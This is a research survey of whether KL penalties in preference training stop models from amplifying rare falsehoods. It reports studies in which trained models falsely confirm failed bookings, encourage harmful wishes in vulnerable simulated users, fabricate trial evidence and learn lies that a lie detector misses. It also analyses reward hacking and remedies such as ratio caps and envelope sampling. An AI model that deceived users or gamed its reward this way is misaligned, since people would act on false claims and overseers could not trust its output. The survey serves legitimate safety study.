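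In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or acted as if it had never tried to book. The false confirmation is a clear case of consequential deception, because the user leaves satisfied but has no ticket.

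The training method, a version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), relied only on random sampling to find such behaviour, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is evidence that training can find and amplify behaviour that the reference policy seldom shows, at least when even a small change in wording improves the ratings.

Like DPO, KTO uses a reference model. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, total divergence from the original model can keep growing, as it can in staged training.

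In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating the others normally.

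Averaging nearly hides such a change, as it does with rare prompts. Raising the probability of a harmful reply from one in 1,000 to 90% takes 5.89 nats for each affected user, but this would average only 0.12 nats over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change either, and some models scored better on them after training than before.

Williams and colleagues used AI judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic about critics with consistent blind spots.

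The main weakness is that the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows how training responds to such a reward, not how often real people would give one. The researchers argue that at least a small minority plausibly would, and the 2% result suggests that a small minority is enough.

### Which steps have these studies tested?

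The argument about KL budgets holds only if the reference policy sometimes produces the falsehood, the judge rewards it, and training makes it more common. For the harm to be real, the trained policy's falsehoods must also deceive people.

| Study | Falsehoods at the start | What the reward favoured | Result | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | About one per trial | Arguments with fabrications, among others | More than six per trial | No |
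| Hackenburg and colleagues | A minority of claims | Replies with more claims | 2.22 points fewer accurate claims | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Many wrong answers | Convincing arguments and passing simple tests | Similar accuracy, but people accepted more wrong answers | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | Rare in most settings | Lies and encouragement, from some or all users | Both became common | No |

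Falsehood increased most when the judges were simulated, and these judges were easier to fool than people. The study with the most precisely known divergence used selection rather than training, and false claims did not clearly earn higher rewards in it. A full test of the odds formula would measure a particular falsehood's starting share, its reward gap and the divergence in the same run.

### Did the models know that the claims were false?

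Training might produce falsehoods by making a model worse at distinguishing real evidence from invented evidence. Those falsehoods would be mistakes rather than lies.

Wei and colleagues tested this by taking 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They gave the case and its evidence to versions of the model from all three stages and asked whether each claim was true. In one format, they asked the question directly. In the other, they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with the question and require a truthful answer.

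When given the same claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true. All versions made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. Both findings suggest that training weakened the model's ability to recognise its own inventions. But fabrications from later in training, such as a surveillance video in a historical trial, were easier to identify. The researchers conclude that both deception and honest error contributed to the falsehoods.

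Honest error can't be the whole explanation, because models given added training in spotting fabricated evidence became nearly perfect at it but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty for misconduct reduced those strategies without making the models much better at detection. However, this measure counts the kinds of misconduct in each trial, so it could miss a fall in the number of fabricated claims. In other runs, the prosecutor's instructions listed the forbidden strategies, and the prosecutor acknowledged them in its written reasoning but still used them in its arguments.

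The booking assistant is harder to excuse, because the error message was in the conversation and, before training, the model usually reported it. Williams and colleagues also let their trained models reason privately before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Training hadn't used this reasoning, so it hadn't directly rewarded the rationalisations.

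For QuALITY, missing information is a much better explanation. A policy that had seen only the opening of a story usually didn't have enough information to identify the right answer, and it could increase its reward only by stating its guess more confidently.

The model's knowledge doesn't affect the tilt, but it matters for detection. If training had taught a model to reassure people about the two drugs and also weakened its knowledge of how the drugs interact, asking it to check its own answer would help less.

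Looking inside the model may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on wrong programs from their trained model. It did little better than guessing, although the same method had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly.

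## Does a stronger KL penalty keep a policy honest?

A stronger KL penalty can keep a policy honest if the reference policy is honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this most directly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained models on a reward that favoured lies that a lie detector missed, and varied the KL penalty's strength, β.

### Training with a lie detector

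Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it, so the model always has the information it needs to be honest.

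The lie detector is a probe of the model's internal activity. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it only to label the rest. The labels simulate a company where cheap raters prefer a lie if it hasn't been flagged, while expensive raters check the flagged answers and prefer the truth. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the labels favour a lie over the truth 73% of the time if it is undetected and 12% of the time if it is detected.

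The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against it. The reference model was the same Llama model, fine-tuned to imitate the preferred answers, and it rarely lied.

When the detector caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the trained policy's answers were deceptive at β values below 0.05, and this share fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, the policies stayed mostly honest and β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the KL penalty, which developers usually regard as protection against degenerate text, helped keep the models honest.

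The penalty doesn't explain honesty under every training method. With DPO and a 90% detector, fewer than 10% of answers were deceptive even at very low values of β. DPO doesn't sample answers from the model during training, so there was little chance of finding the lies that would earn the highest reward.

### What the ideal tilt predicts

The odds formula gives a prediction to compare with these results. The detector always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so exposure depends on the answer, not on chance. If the detector catches a share t of the reference's lies, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of lying by

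t · exp(−2/β) + (1 − t) · exp(1/β)

The numbers −2 and 1 are the rewards for a detected and an undetected lie, respectively, minus the reward for telling the truth. In the table, the reference policy lies in 5% of its answers, a figure chosen for illustration.

| β | Multiplier at 70% detection | Lies after the tilt | Multiplier at 91% detection | Lies after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.5% | 0.84 | 4.3% |
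| 1 | 0.91 | 4.6% | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 10.5% | 0.68 | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 46% | 4.9 | 21% |
| 0.1 | about 6,600 | 99.7% | about 2,000 | 99% |

At 70% detection, lies earn an average reward of −0.1, compared with 1 for the truth, so weak optimisation makes lies slightly rarer. But strong optimisation favours the undetected lies, as it favoured the most persuasive falsehoods in the earlier example.

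The formula also shows why raising β indefinitely doesn't help. At 70% detection, the tilt reduces lying most at a β of about 2, where the share of lies falls from 5% to 3.8%. Above that, the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference, so the policy retains more of the reference's lies. The original Llama model, before it learned to imitate the preferred answers, lied 22% of the time on this dataset. With that model as the reference, a very strong penalty would have kept the policy lying at about that rate.

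Results from larger models support this role for the reference. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* compared 14 groups of experiments, holding the divergence at a fixed target. In every group, the trained policy told more undetected lies when its reference told more of them and when its reward model scored them more highly. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable in size in 12 of the groups. These are only correlations, but they fit the odds formula.

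With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of undetected lies fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. One reason the paper gives for such declines is that the larger reference models were more honest.

### Why did the better detector work so well?

The table predicts almost complete deception at 91% detection and a β of 0.1, yet the trained policies stayed mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model did not learn from the few undetected lies in its training data.

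The formula assumes that the reward model can perfectly distinguish the lies the detector misses from those it catches. If it couldn't, it would have to score all lies alike. At 91% detection, the labels favour the lie in about 17% of comparisons overall, so every lie would score about 1.6 below the truth. At a β of 0.1, the tilt would then practically eliminate lying. On this explanation, the policy stayed honest because the reward model hadn't learned to reward the lies the detector misses, and the penalty contributed little.

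Another experiment supports part of this account. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of comparisons, and policies trained against it were generally more deceptive. This reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when it caught 88%. The share of deceptive answers was about 90% at the lower detection rate and about 25% at the higher one. The researchers doubt that the change in recognition alone can explain the drop.

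A more accurate reward model made the policy less honest here because it had better learned the raters' preference for unflagged lies. Fitting a reward model more closely to its labels improves honesty only if the labels favour honest answers.

The experiment and the formula use different scales for β. The formula uses rewards of 2, 1 and −1, whereas the policies trained on a reward model's scores, which could be closer together or further apart. GRPO also rescales rewards, which can change the balance between reward and penalty, and a small bonus for less predictable text affected the optimum too. An experimental β of 0.1 could therefore correspond to a much larger or smaller value in the table. The experiment and the formula still agree on the direction of the effect at 70% detection.

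Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularisation towards a trusted, honest reference. They aren't sure that this is practical for frontier models, since recipes for reasoning models use ever smaller values of β. A penalty may also have little effect on other kinds of exploitation. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in environments with loopholes in their rules and found that a KL penalty changed the models' behaviour only marginally. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in 2026 that a KL penalty can make a model's stated reasoning a less faithful account of what it does.

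### Moving the reference

Even a large β gives little lasting protection if developers keep replacing the reference with the latest policy, as in the earlier example of training in stages. Researchers call each replacement a *reference reset*.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues derive the combined effect of repeated rounds in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The first round multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. The second round starts from the result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the total factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single round with a penalty of β/k.

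In the two-drug example, suppose β is 1, the reward gap is 1 and every round reaches its optimum. The false claim again starts out in 1% of answers.

| Rounds completed | Equivalent β in one round | False answers | Nats from the latest reference | Nats from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
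| 6 | 0.167 | 80% | 0.09 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.32 |

The divergence from the latest reference never exceeds 0.13 nats and totals only 0.48 over all eight rounds. The final policy is nine times as far from the original reference. A developer who tracked only the penalised divergence would see small values throughout, with a decline in the last round. Also measuring the divergence from the original model would reveal the change.

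Developers have a practical reason to reset the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training runs the KL term can dominate the loss, so the policy almost stops changing. Its recipe then replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. This removes the restraint just when it has become strong enough to hold the policy in place.

### Do resets make training exploit the judge more?

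Resets can help a policy reach the highest-scoring answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that basic reinforcement learning with a fixed reference can stall. The probability of the best answer falls almost to zero while the average reward rises, because the policy first moves towards answers that are good but not the best. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps, even if the reference gave the best answer at least one time in six.

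With resets, a strong penalty keeps each round close to a policy that still gives the best answer fairly often, and successive rounds can move the policy all the way to that answer. Huang and colleagues prove this for simplified policies that learn on top of fixed features. "Best" here means highest reward, so if a judge overrates the false claim about the drugs, the theorem applies to that claim. Resets would then make the tilt a better predictor of where training ends up.

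The effect on true quality can be better than this suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true standard and a smaller one, trained on its preferences, as the judge. They compared a fixed β of 0.06 with a β of 0.3 combined with resets every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps, the judge's scores were similar, roughly as the formula predicts, but the true scores were significantly higher with resets.

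With tuned penalties, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. On a broader set of instructions, resets helped one of three Qwen models slightly and did worse than a fixed penalty for the other two. On summaries, gradually lowering β without moving the reference gave part of the benefit.

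The researchers' explanation is that long rounds lead the policy to *flat* regions, where small changes to its weights barely affect the score. They found that the judge tended to be more accurate there, since many of its mistakes are narrow peaks that reward one odd kind of text. They acknowledge that a judge could also have broad, flat mistakes. None of these experiments measured honesty, but a persuasive falsehood may well produce a mistake of this kind, because a judge who believes the two drugs are safe together would overrate the claim in almost any wording.

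### A penalty that works like stopping early

Earlier work also suggests that a KL penalty mainly limits how far training goes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a similar setup, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. As they trained a policy against a smaller reward model, its true score rose and then fell. A stronger KL penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training sooner would have, but didn't change the true score at a given divergence. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

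The arithmetic of resets suggests why early stopping and a stronger KL penalty can be so similar. If each training step were a small tilt of the current policy, the policy after k steps would be a larger tilt of the original reference. Stopping earlier and raising β would then both select a point on the same path, and neither would change which answers gain probability. Real training steps only approximate this, and the results with resets show that some methods reach a better true score at the same divergence.

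Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL to compare training methods, partly because a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Their scaling laws describe the average true score over many prompts, and reversing one claim would hardly change that average.

A re-examination of those laws asks how large the budget should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

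√min( ln M, KL budget )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once the budget exceeds about ln M, more divergence brings no further gain and may do harm. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard, and tested both best-of-n and the exponential tilt on samples from a fixed model. The square root of ln M fitted the best true scores closely, although ln M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They did not train any policies.

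With 300,000 comparisons, ln M is 12.6 nats, which is enough to raise a falsehood from one in a million answers to 93% of them. The full formula gives a smaller budget because only some of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. If one in a hundred is relevant, the budget is about 8 nats, which could still raise the same falsehood to 63%. So a budget that suits average quality can be far too large to rule out a particular lie.

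Aouad and colleagues also assume that the labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, which rules out raters who systematically prefer a falsehood. If the raters don't know pharmacology, collecting more comparisons from them would raise the recommended budget, and the reward model would learn their mistake more precisely.

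## What can a KL bound guarantee, and what would guarantee more?

A KL bound puts a ceiling on how common any rare event can become. If the reference makes a false claim with probability p, every policy satisfies

share of false answers ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* states this for any event and any two distributions. It follows from the two-outcome formula, whose entropy term never exceeds ln 2. The ceiling doesn't depend on what the judge rewards or how the developer trained the policy, so anyone who knows the divergence and p can use it.

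At a KL of 1 nat, the ceiling is 37% for a claim that appears in one in a hundred of the reference's answers, and 12% for one that appears in one in a million. The exact maximums are 36% and 9.5%. Once KL + ln 2 exceeds ln(1/p), the ceiling passes 100%, so it no longer limits anything. For the false claim about the two drugs, this happens above 3.9 nats.

Suppose a developer wants a KL budget to guarantee that the policy makes a certain claim in at most 1% of answers. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the guarantee holds only if the reference makes the claim no more than once in 6 million answers. With 1 nat, the limit is about once in 10^46 answers, which is too rare to confirm by sampling.

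### A ceiling on average harm

A rare claim can matter more than a common one if it does enough damage. Let H be the harm an answer does, on any scale that starts at zero. For every positive number λ,

average harm ≤ ( KL + ln E_ref[ exp(λH) ] ) / λ

Here E_ref is the average over the reference's answers. The inequality comes from the derivation of the exponential tilt, which showed that no policy can raise the penalised objective above β ln Z. That is true for any reward, so we can replace the reward with harm and β with 1/λ, then rearrange. Each λ gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest ceiling is the most useful.

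The table uses a budget of 1 nat and the best λ for each row.

| Reference makes the claim | Harm each time | Reference's average harm | Ceiling on the policy's average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| 1 time in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 95 |
| 1 time in a billion | 1 million | 0.001 | 59,000 |

The reference policy does the same average harm in every row, but the ceiling rises more than 200,000-fold. When harms are large, the average of exp(λH) stays manageable only if λ is tiny. The formula divides the KL by λ, so a tiny λ gives a very large ceiling. A policy can reach this ceiling, since one that makes the claim as often as the budget allows does exactly this much harm.

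If harm has no upper limit, and the chance of a harm falls slowly enough as its size grows, E_ref[exp(λH)] is infinite for every λ. The inequality still holds, but it gives no finite bound.

### When the judge's errors have heavy tails

The same mathematics applies to rewards. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards under the reference policy have a heavy tail, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

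Their proof builds such a policy. It copies the reference almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer whose reward is above some high threshold. The table compares a heavy-tailed reference, where the chance that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³, with a light-tailed one, where it is exp(−x). In every row, the policy's average reward is at least about 10 above the reference's.

| Reward threshold | Policy exceeds it in | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
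|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% of answers | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the gain requires almost no KL divergence if the threshold is high enough. With the light tail, this method requires about 10 nats at any threshold, and no other method can raise the average by 10 with less than 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with light tails, limiting the divergence limits the gain in reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

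If the reward is true quality plus the judge's error, and only the error has a heavy tail, a policy can earn unlimited reward through the error while its true quality ends up no better than the reference's. The researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show only that such policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on how the training proceeds.

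Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If error and quality are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true quality of the best policy without limit. Independence is a demanding condition, and they say it seems to fail in practice. An unbiased judge isn't enough, because the size of its errors can still depend on quality. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones, equally likely to be too high or too low. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers that the judge scored too high, so true quality stops improving however hard the policy is optimised.

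A persuasive falsehood directly breaks the independence condition, because the judge overrates the answer when it is false. It doesn't need a heavy tail either, since a reward gap of 1 was enough in the two-drug example.

Current reward models probably don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues looked at two public ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model followed roughly a bell curve. For random strings of tokens, the larger model's scores were ambiguous evidence about the tail. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

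If the tails are light, heavy-tailed error can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall as training went on. Kwa's team think the scores probably fell because error and quality depend on each other.

A bounded reward removes the heavy tail. Many of the judges discussed so far already have one, since their output is a probability or a pass/fail result. Clipping rewards to a fixed range has a disadvantage when real outcomes vary enormously. As the researchers point out, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. A bounded reward also doesn't limit the harm, since the judge may give at most one point for reassuring someone about the two drugs, whatever happens to the person who takes them.

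### Close to the reference, far from honest people

Developers want a policy to stay close to the reference because the reference learned from people they trust. But a policy can be far from those people even when it is close to the reference and the reference is close to them. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. If the trusted people never take some action and the reference sometimes does, a policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the people.

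Training the reference model to predict people's text doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(people ‖ reference). An answer that people almost never give adds almost nothing to that divergence.

Suppose pharmacists make the false claim about the two drugs once in a million answers, and a model trained to imitate them makes it in 1% of its answers.

| Pair | Divergence |
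|---|---|
| KL(pharmacists ‖ reference) | 0.01 nats |
| KL(policy ‖ reference), policy false half the time | 1.61 nats |
| KL(policy ‖ pharmacists), same policy | 6.21 nats |

The imitation looks excellent by its own measure. But a developer who allowed 1.61 nats of divergence from the reference, thinking this was nearly the same as 1.61 nats from the pharmacists, would have allowed almost four times as much divergence from the pharmacists.

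Closeness does carry over under a stronger condition. If the reference never gives any answer more than C times as often as the trusted people do, then

KL(policy ‖ people) ≤ KL(policy ‖ reference) + ln C

because the log-ratio of policy to people is the sum of the two log-ratios in between. In this example C is 10,000, which adds 9.2 nats. To make C small, a developer has to prevent the reference from overestimating anything that people rarely do, and ordinary imitation gives little incentive for that.

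### Capping the ratio

KL divergence averages log-ratios, so a policy can make one answer hundreds of times more common and still have a modest divergence. A *ratio cap* prevents this by limiting how many times more often the policy can give any answer than the reference does. Under a cap of ten, a false claim that appears in 0.1% of the reference's answers can appear in at most 1% of the policy's, because each answer containing the claim can become at most ten times as common.

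A ratio cap also limits average harm, however large the individual harms are. Every answer becomes at most ten times as common, so the average harm is at most ten times the reference's. In the earlier table of harms, the average would be at most 0.01 in all three rows.

In AI safety, this idea is called *quantilization*. A quantilizer with a cap of ten chooses at random from the top tenth of the reference's answers, as ranked by the judge. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it as an "error-tolerant" alternative to maximising a goal that may leave out something important. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple chosen at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected it. *Embedded Agency* also asks how to estimate the expected error or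 decide how much risk to accept.

Best-of-n sampling can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, so it obeys a ratio cap of n. Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of selection with 12 replies, and their study is the nearest thing to a test of how such a cap affects truthfulness. Selection lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, though false claims weren't clearly more persuasive in that study.

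A cap on how much a probability can rise relative to the reference model has to apply to the whole answer. If each token's probability could rise tenfold, the probability of a 600-token answer could rise by a factor of up to 10^600. Replacing the reference model between rounds of training also weakens the cap, because two rounds with a cap of ten allow a total factor of 100.

### Penalising large ratios more heavily

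A chi-squared penalty is stricter than a KL penalty and looser than a ratio cap. The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio of policy to reference probability over the policy's answers, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio instead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that the chi-squared penalty therefore grows exponentially with the log-ratio, while the KL penalty grows only linearly.

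When a false claim is rare under the reference, a bound on chi-squared divergence gives much more protection than a bound on KL. Raising the claim's probability from 0.1% to 50% requires 2.76 nats of KL but about 249 units of chi-squared divergence. Raising it to 50% from one in a million requires 6.21 nats, or about 250,000 units of chi-squared divergence.

A policy with a ratio cap of ten has a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at most 9. With these limits as budgets, the table shows the largest share of false answers that each rule allows.

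| Reference makes the claim | KL of 2.3 nats | Chi-squared of 9 | Ratio cap of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 43% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 1 time in a million | 20% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

Some alternatives to KL are no stricter. Cohen and colleagues considered a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a policy could raise the probability of its highest-scoring answer from zero to 10%. They prove that under such a limit only actions that are optimal for the reward become more common, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people it imitates. If the reward is wrong, those may be the actions to avoid.

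Laidlaw's team prove a guarantee for chi-squared divergence that takes the judge's quality into account. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's reward and the true reward over the reference's answers, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. If ρ is positive,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in the judge's reward − √( (1 − ρ²) · chi-squared ) ]

At a correlation of 0.94 and a chi-squared divergence of 9, a policy that raises the judge's reward by slightly more than one standard deviation is guaranteed to be better than the reference on average. If the correlation is perfect, the penalty is zero.

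Rare, serious harm also weakens this guarantee. Suppose a judge measures ordinary quality perfectly, with a standard deviation of 1, but adds 1 point for a false claim that appears in one answer in 1,000. If the claim does 10 points of harm, the correlation is about 0.94. If it does 1,000 points of harm, the correlation is almost zero, and the guarantee is practically useless to the developer. A judge can therefore look well correlated only because nobody has counted the harm it misses. The guarantee also applies to the average, so better writing elsewhere could offset a new lie.

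In practice, KL and chi-squared penalties performed similarly when Laidlaw and colleagues tested them on a language model. They trained the model against a small reward model and scored it with a larger one, which they treated as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, while training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. They did not measure deception.

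They found larger gains in simulations where actions change what happens next. In one, a policy controlling a diabetic patient's insulin could stay close to the reference policy's choices by giving slightly less each time, yet the patient's glucose would end up far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences from the reference in the situations the policy reached worked better than penalising differences in its choices. The two penalties are equivalent for single answers from a chatbot, but the researchers expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

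### The price of stricter rules

Stricter limits restrict rare correct answers as much as rare deceptive ones. If training could make no answer more than ten times as likely, a model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts could learn to solve it at most once in 100, whereas a KL budget of 2.3 nats would allow a success rate of 43%.

Ordinary changes of style also use up the KL budget. A whole-answer cap of ten keeps the total divergence under 2.3 nats, well below the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for short stories. Developers who want a new tone as well as better answers would probably find that cap unworkable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in research and then disappeared from the next version of the model they were meant for.

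All these rules treat true and false answers alike. To do better, a method needs either a better reference or some information about which answers are false.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from growing. They require that the policy agree with a user's false belief no more often than the reference does, and then find the policy closest to the ordinary tilt that meets this requirement. It turns out to be another tilt, with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward of every answer that agrees. In the notation used here,

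penalty = β · ln( M(false) / M(true) )

or zero if that is negative. M is the same average of exp(r/β) as in the odds formula, so the penalty exactly cancels the multiplier. When all false answers about the drugs score 1 above the warnings, the penalty is 1 and the false claim stays at 1%.

The correction controls the total share of false answers but not which kinds make up that share. In the earlier example with clumsy and persuasive falsehoods, a penalty of 1.42 at a β of 0.25 keeps false answers at 1% overall, but persuasive ones rise from 0.1% of all answers to almost 1%. The policy also isn't required to be more honest than the reference model, so if the reference model agrees with a mistaken user a fifth of the time, the policy may too.

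Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts. Shapira's team therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts where the user believes something false. It keeps the average share from rising, but the share on a particular prompt can still rise.

Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement, and someone has to know which prompts contain a false belief. The team suggest using another language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity as the detector. They warn that agreement can be implicit, such as through selective framing, and that a policy trained against a detector may exploit the detector's mistakes.

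A fairly good detector can fail badly if it always misses the same kind of false answer. Suppose it catches nine in ten of the false answers about the drugs. With the penalty set at 1, the share of false answers rises from 1% to 6% at a β of 0.25, and to 75% at a β of 0.125, where almost all of them are the kind the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement score. This is the closest thing so far to a test of their proposal on deception. They haven't trained a policy with the minimal correction or measured whether it preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty.

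### Labelling the answers that training would find

Another way to repair the reward is to have experts label some answers and adjust the judge to match. Typical answers are a poor choice to label. In a trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, 256 labels on typical answers barely reduced the errors. They propose *envelope sampling* instead, which searches for answers that training could make common.

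For each possible answer, the method finds the highest probability that answer could reach if the model were tilted towards any reward reasonably close to the judge's. It then samples answers for labelling in proportion to those maximums. A formula makes this practical by letting the developer first tilt the model towards the existing judge, then give extra weight to answers that are still rare under the tilted model. The extra weight matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts.

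In the trivia experiment, about half of the answers sampled this way were wrong. After 256 labels, the tilted model was wrong 2.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% with the uncorrected judge and 3.1% for the original model. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

A second experiment was similar to the situation of the two drugs. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, such as blood pressure, even if the model had invented the readings. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

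| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% |
| Trained on a judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% |
| Trained on a judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% |

The rise from 1.6% to 19.8% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.33 nats. Both models also improved on completeness, so the better judge didn't prevent learning. This is the most direct test of a remedy against consequential falsehood, because an invented blood pressure is a false statement that earned reward and that a doctor might act on. The test was small, with three training runs per judge and no real physicians.

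The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's reward, but the researchers say developers usually can't verify this. The method also depends on labellers who know the answer. In the example of the two drugs, a pharmacologist's labels would help, but labellers with the same gap in knowledge as the judge would repeat its mistake.

### Changing the tilt

Wang and colleagues modify the tilt itself. They raise the reference's probabilities to a power before applying the reward, and allow several models to vote:

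modified tilt ∝ reference^a · exp(r/β)

With a = 1, this is the ordinary tilt. A larger a makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. In the two-drug example with just two possible answers, a = 2 turns the reference's odds of a false answer from 1:99 into 1:9,801. At a β of 0.25, the false share is then 0.6%, compared with 35.5% with a = 1.

For real text, the power applies to each wording separately, which can make a false claim more likely. Suppose the false claim always has the same wording, while the warnings are spread evenly over 1,000 wordings. Squaring the probabilities then raises the false claim from 1% to 9%, even before any reward is applied, because each warning is less common than the false claim. Like a ratio cap, a high power also works against rare truths.

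Wang and colleagues choose the power and the judge's weight using about 200 questions with known answers. They let the weight become negative, so a judge that is wrong more often than chance is still informative. In a test on multiple-choice science questions with a deliberately inaccurate judge, this kept accuracy at or above the original model's. Pooling four small language models also improved most results on school mathematics, though they show that pooling helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

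They did not test deception. Their calibration assumes that the questions with known answers resemble the ones the model will be asked later. A judge could do well on all 200 questions and still overrate one claim about drugs.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would replace the reference with a *pessimistic imitator*. It starts from a large collection of possible models of the trusted people and keeps those that remain plausible given the people's past actions. It then assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

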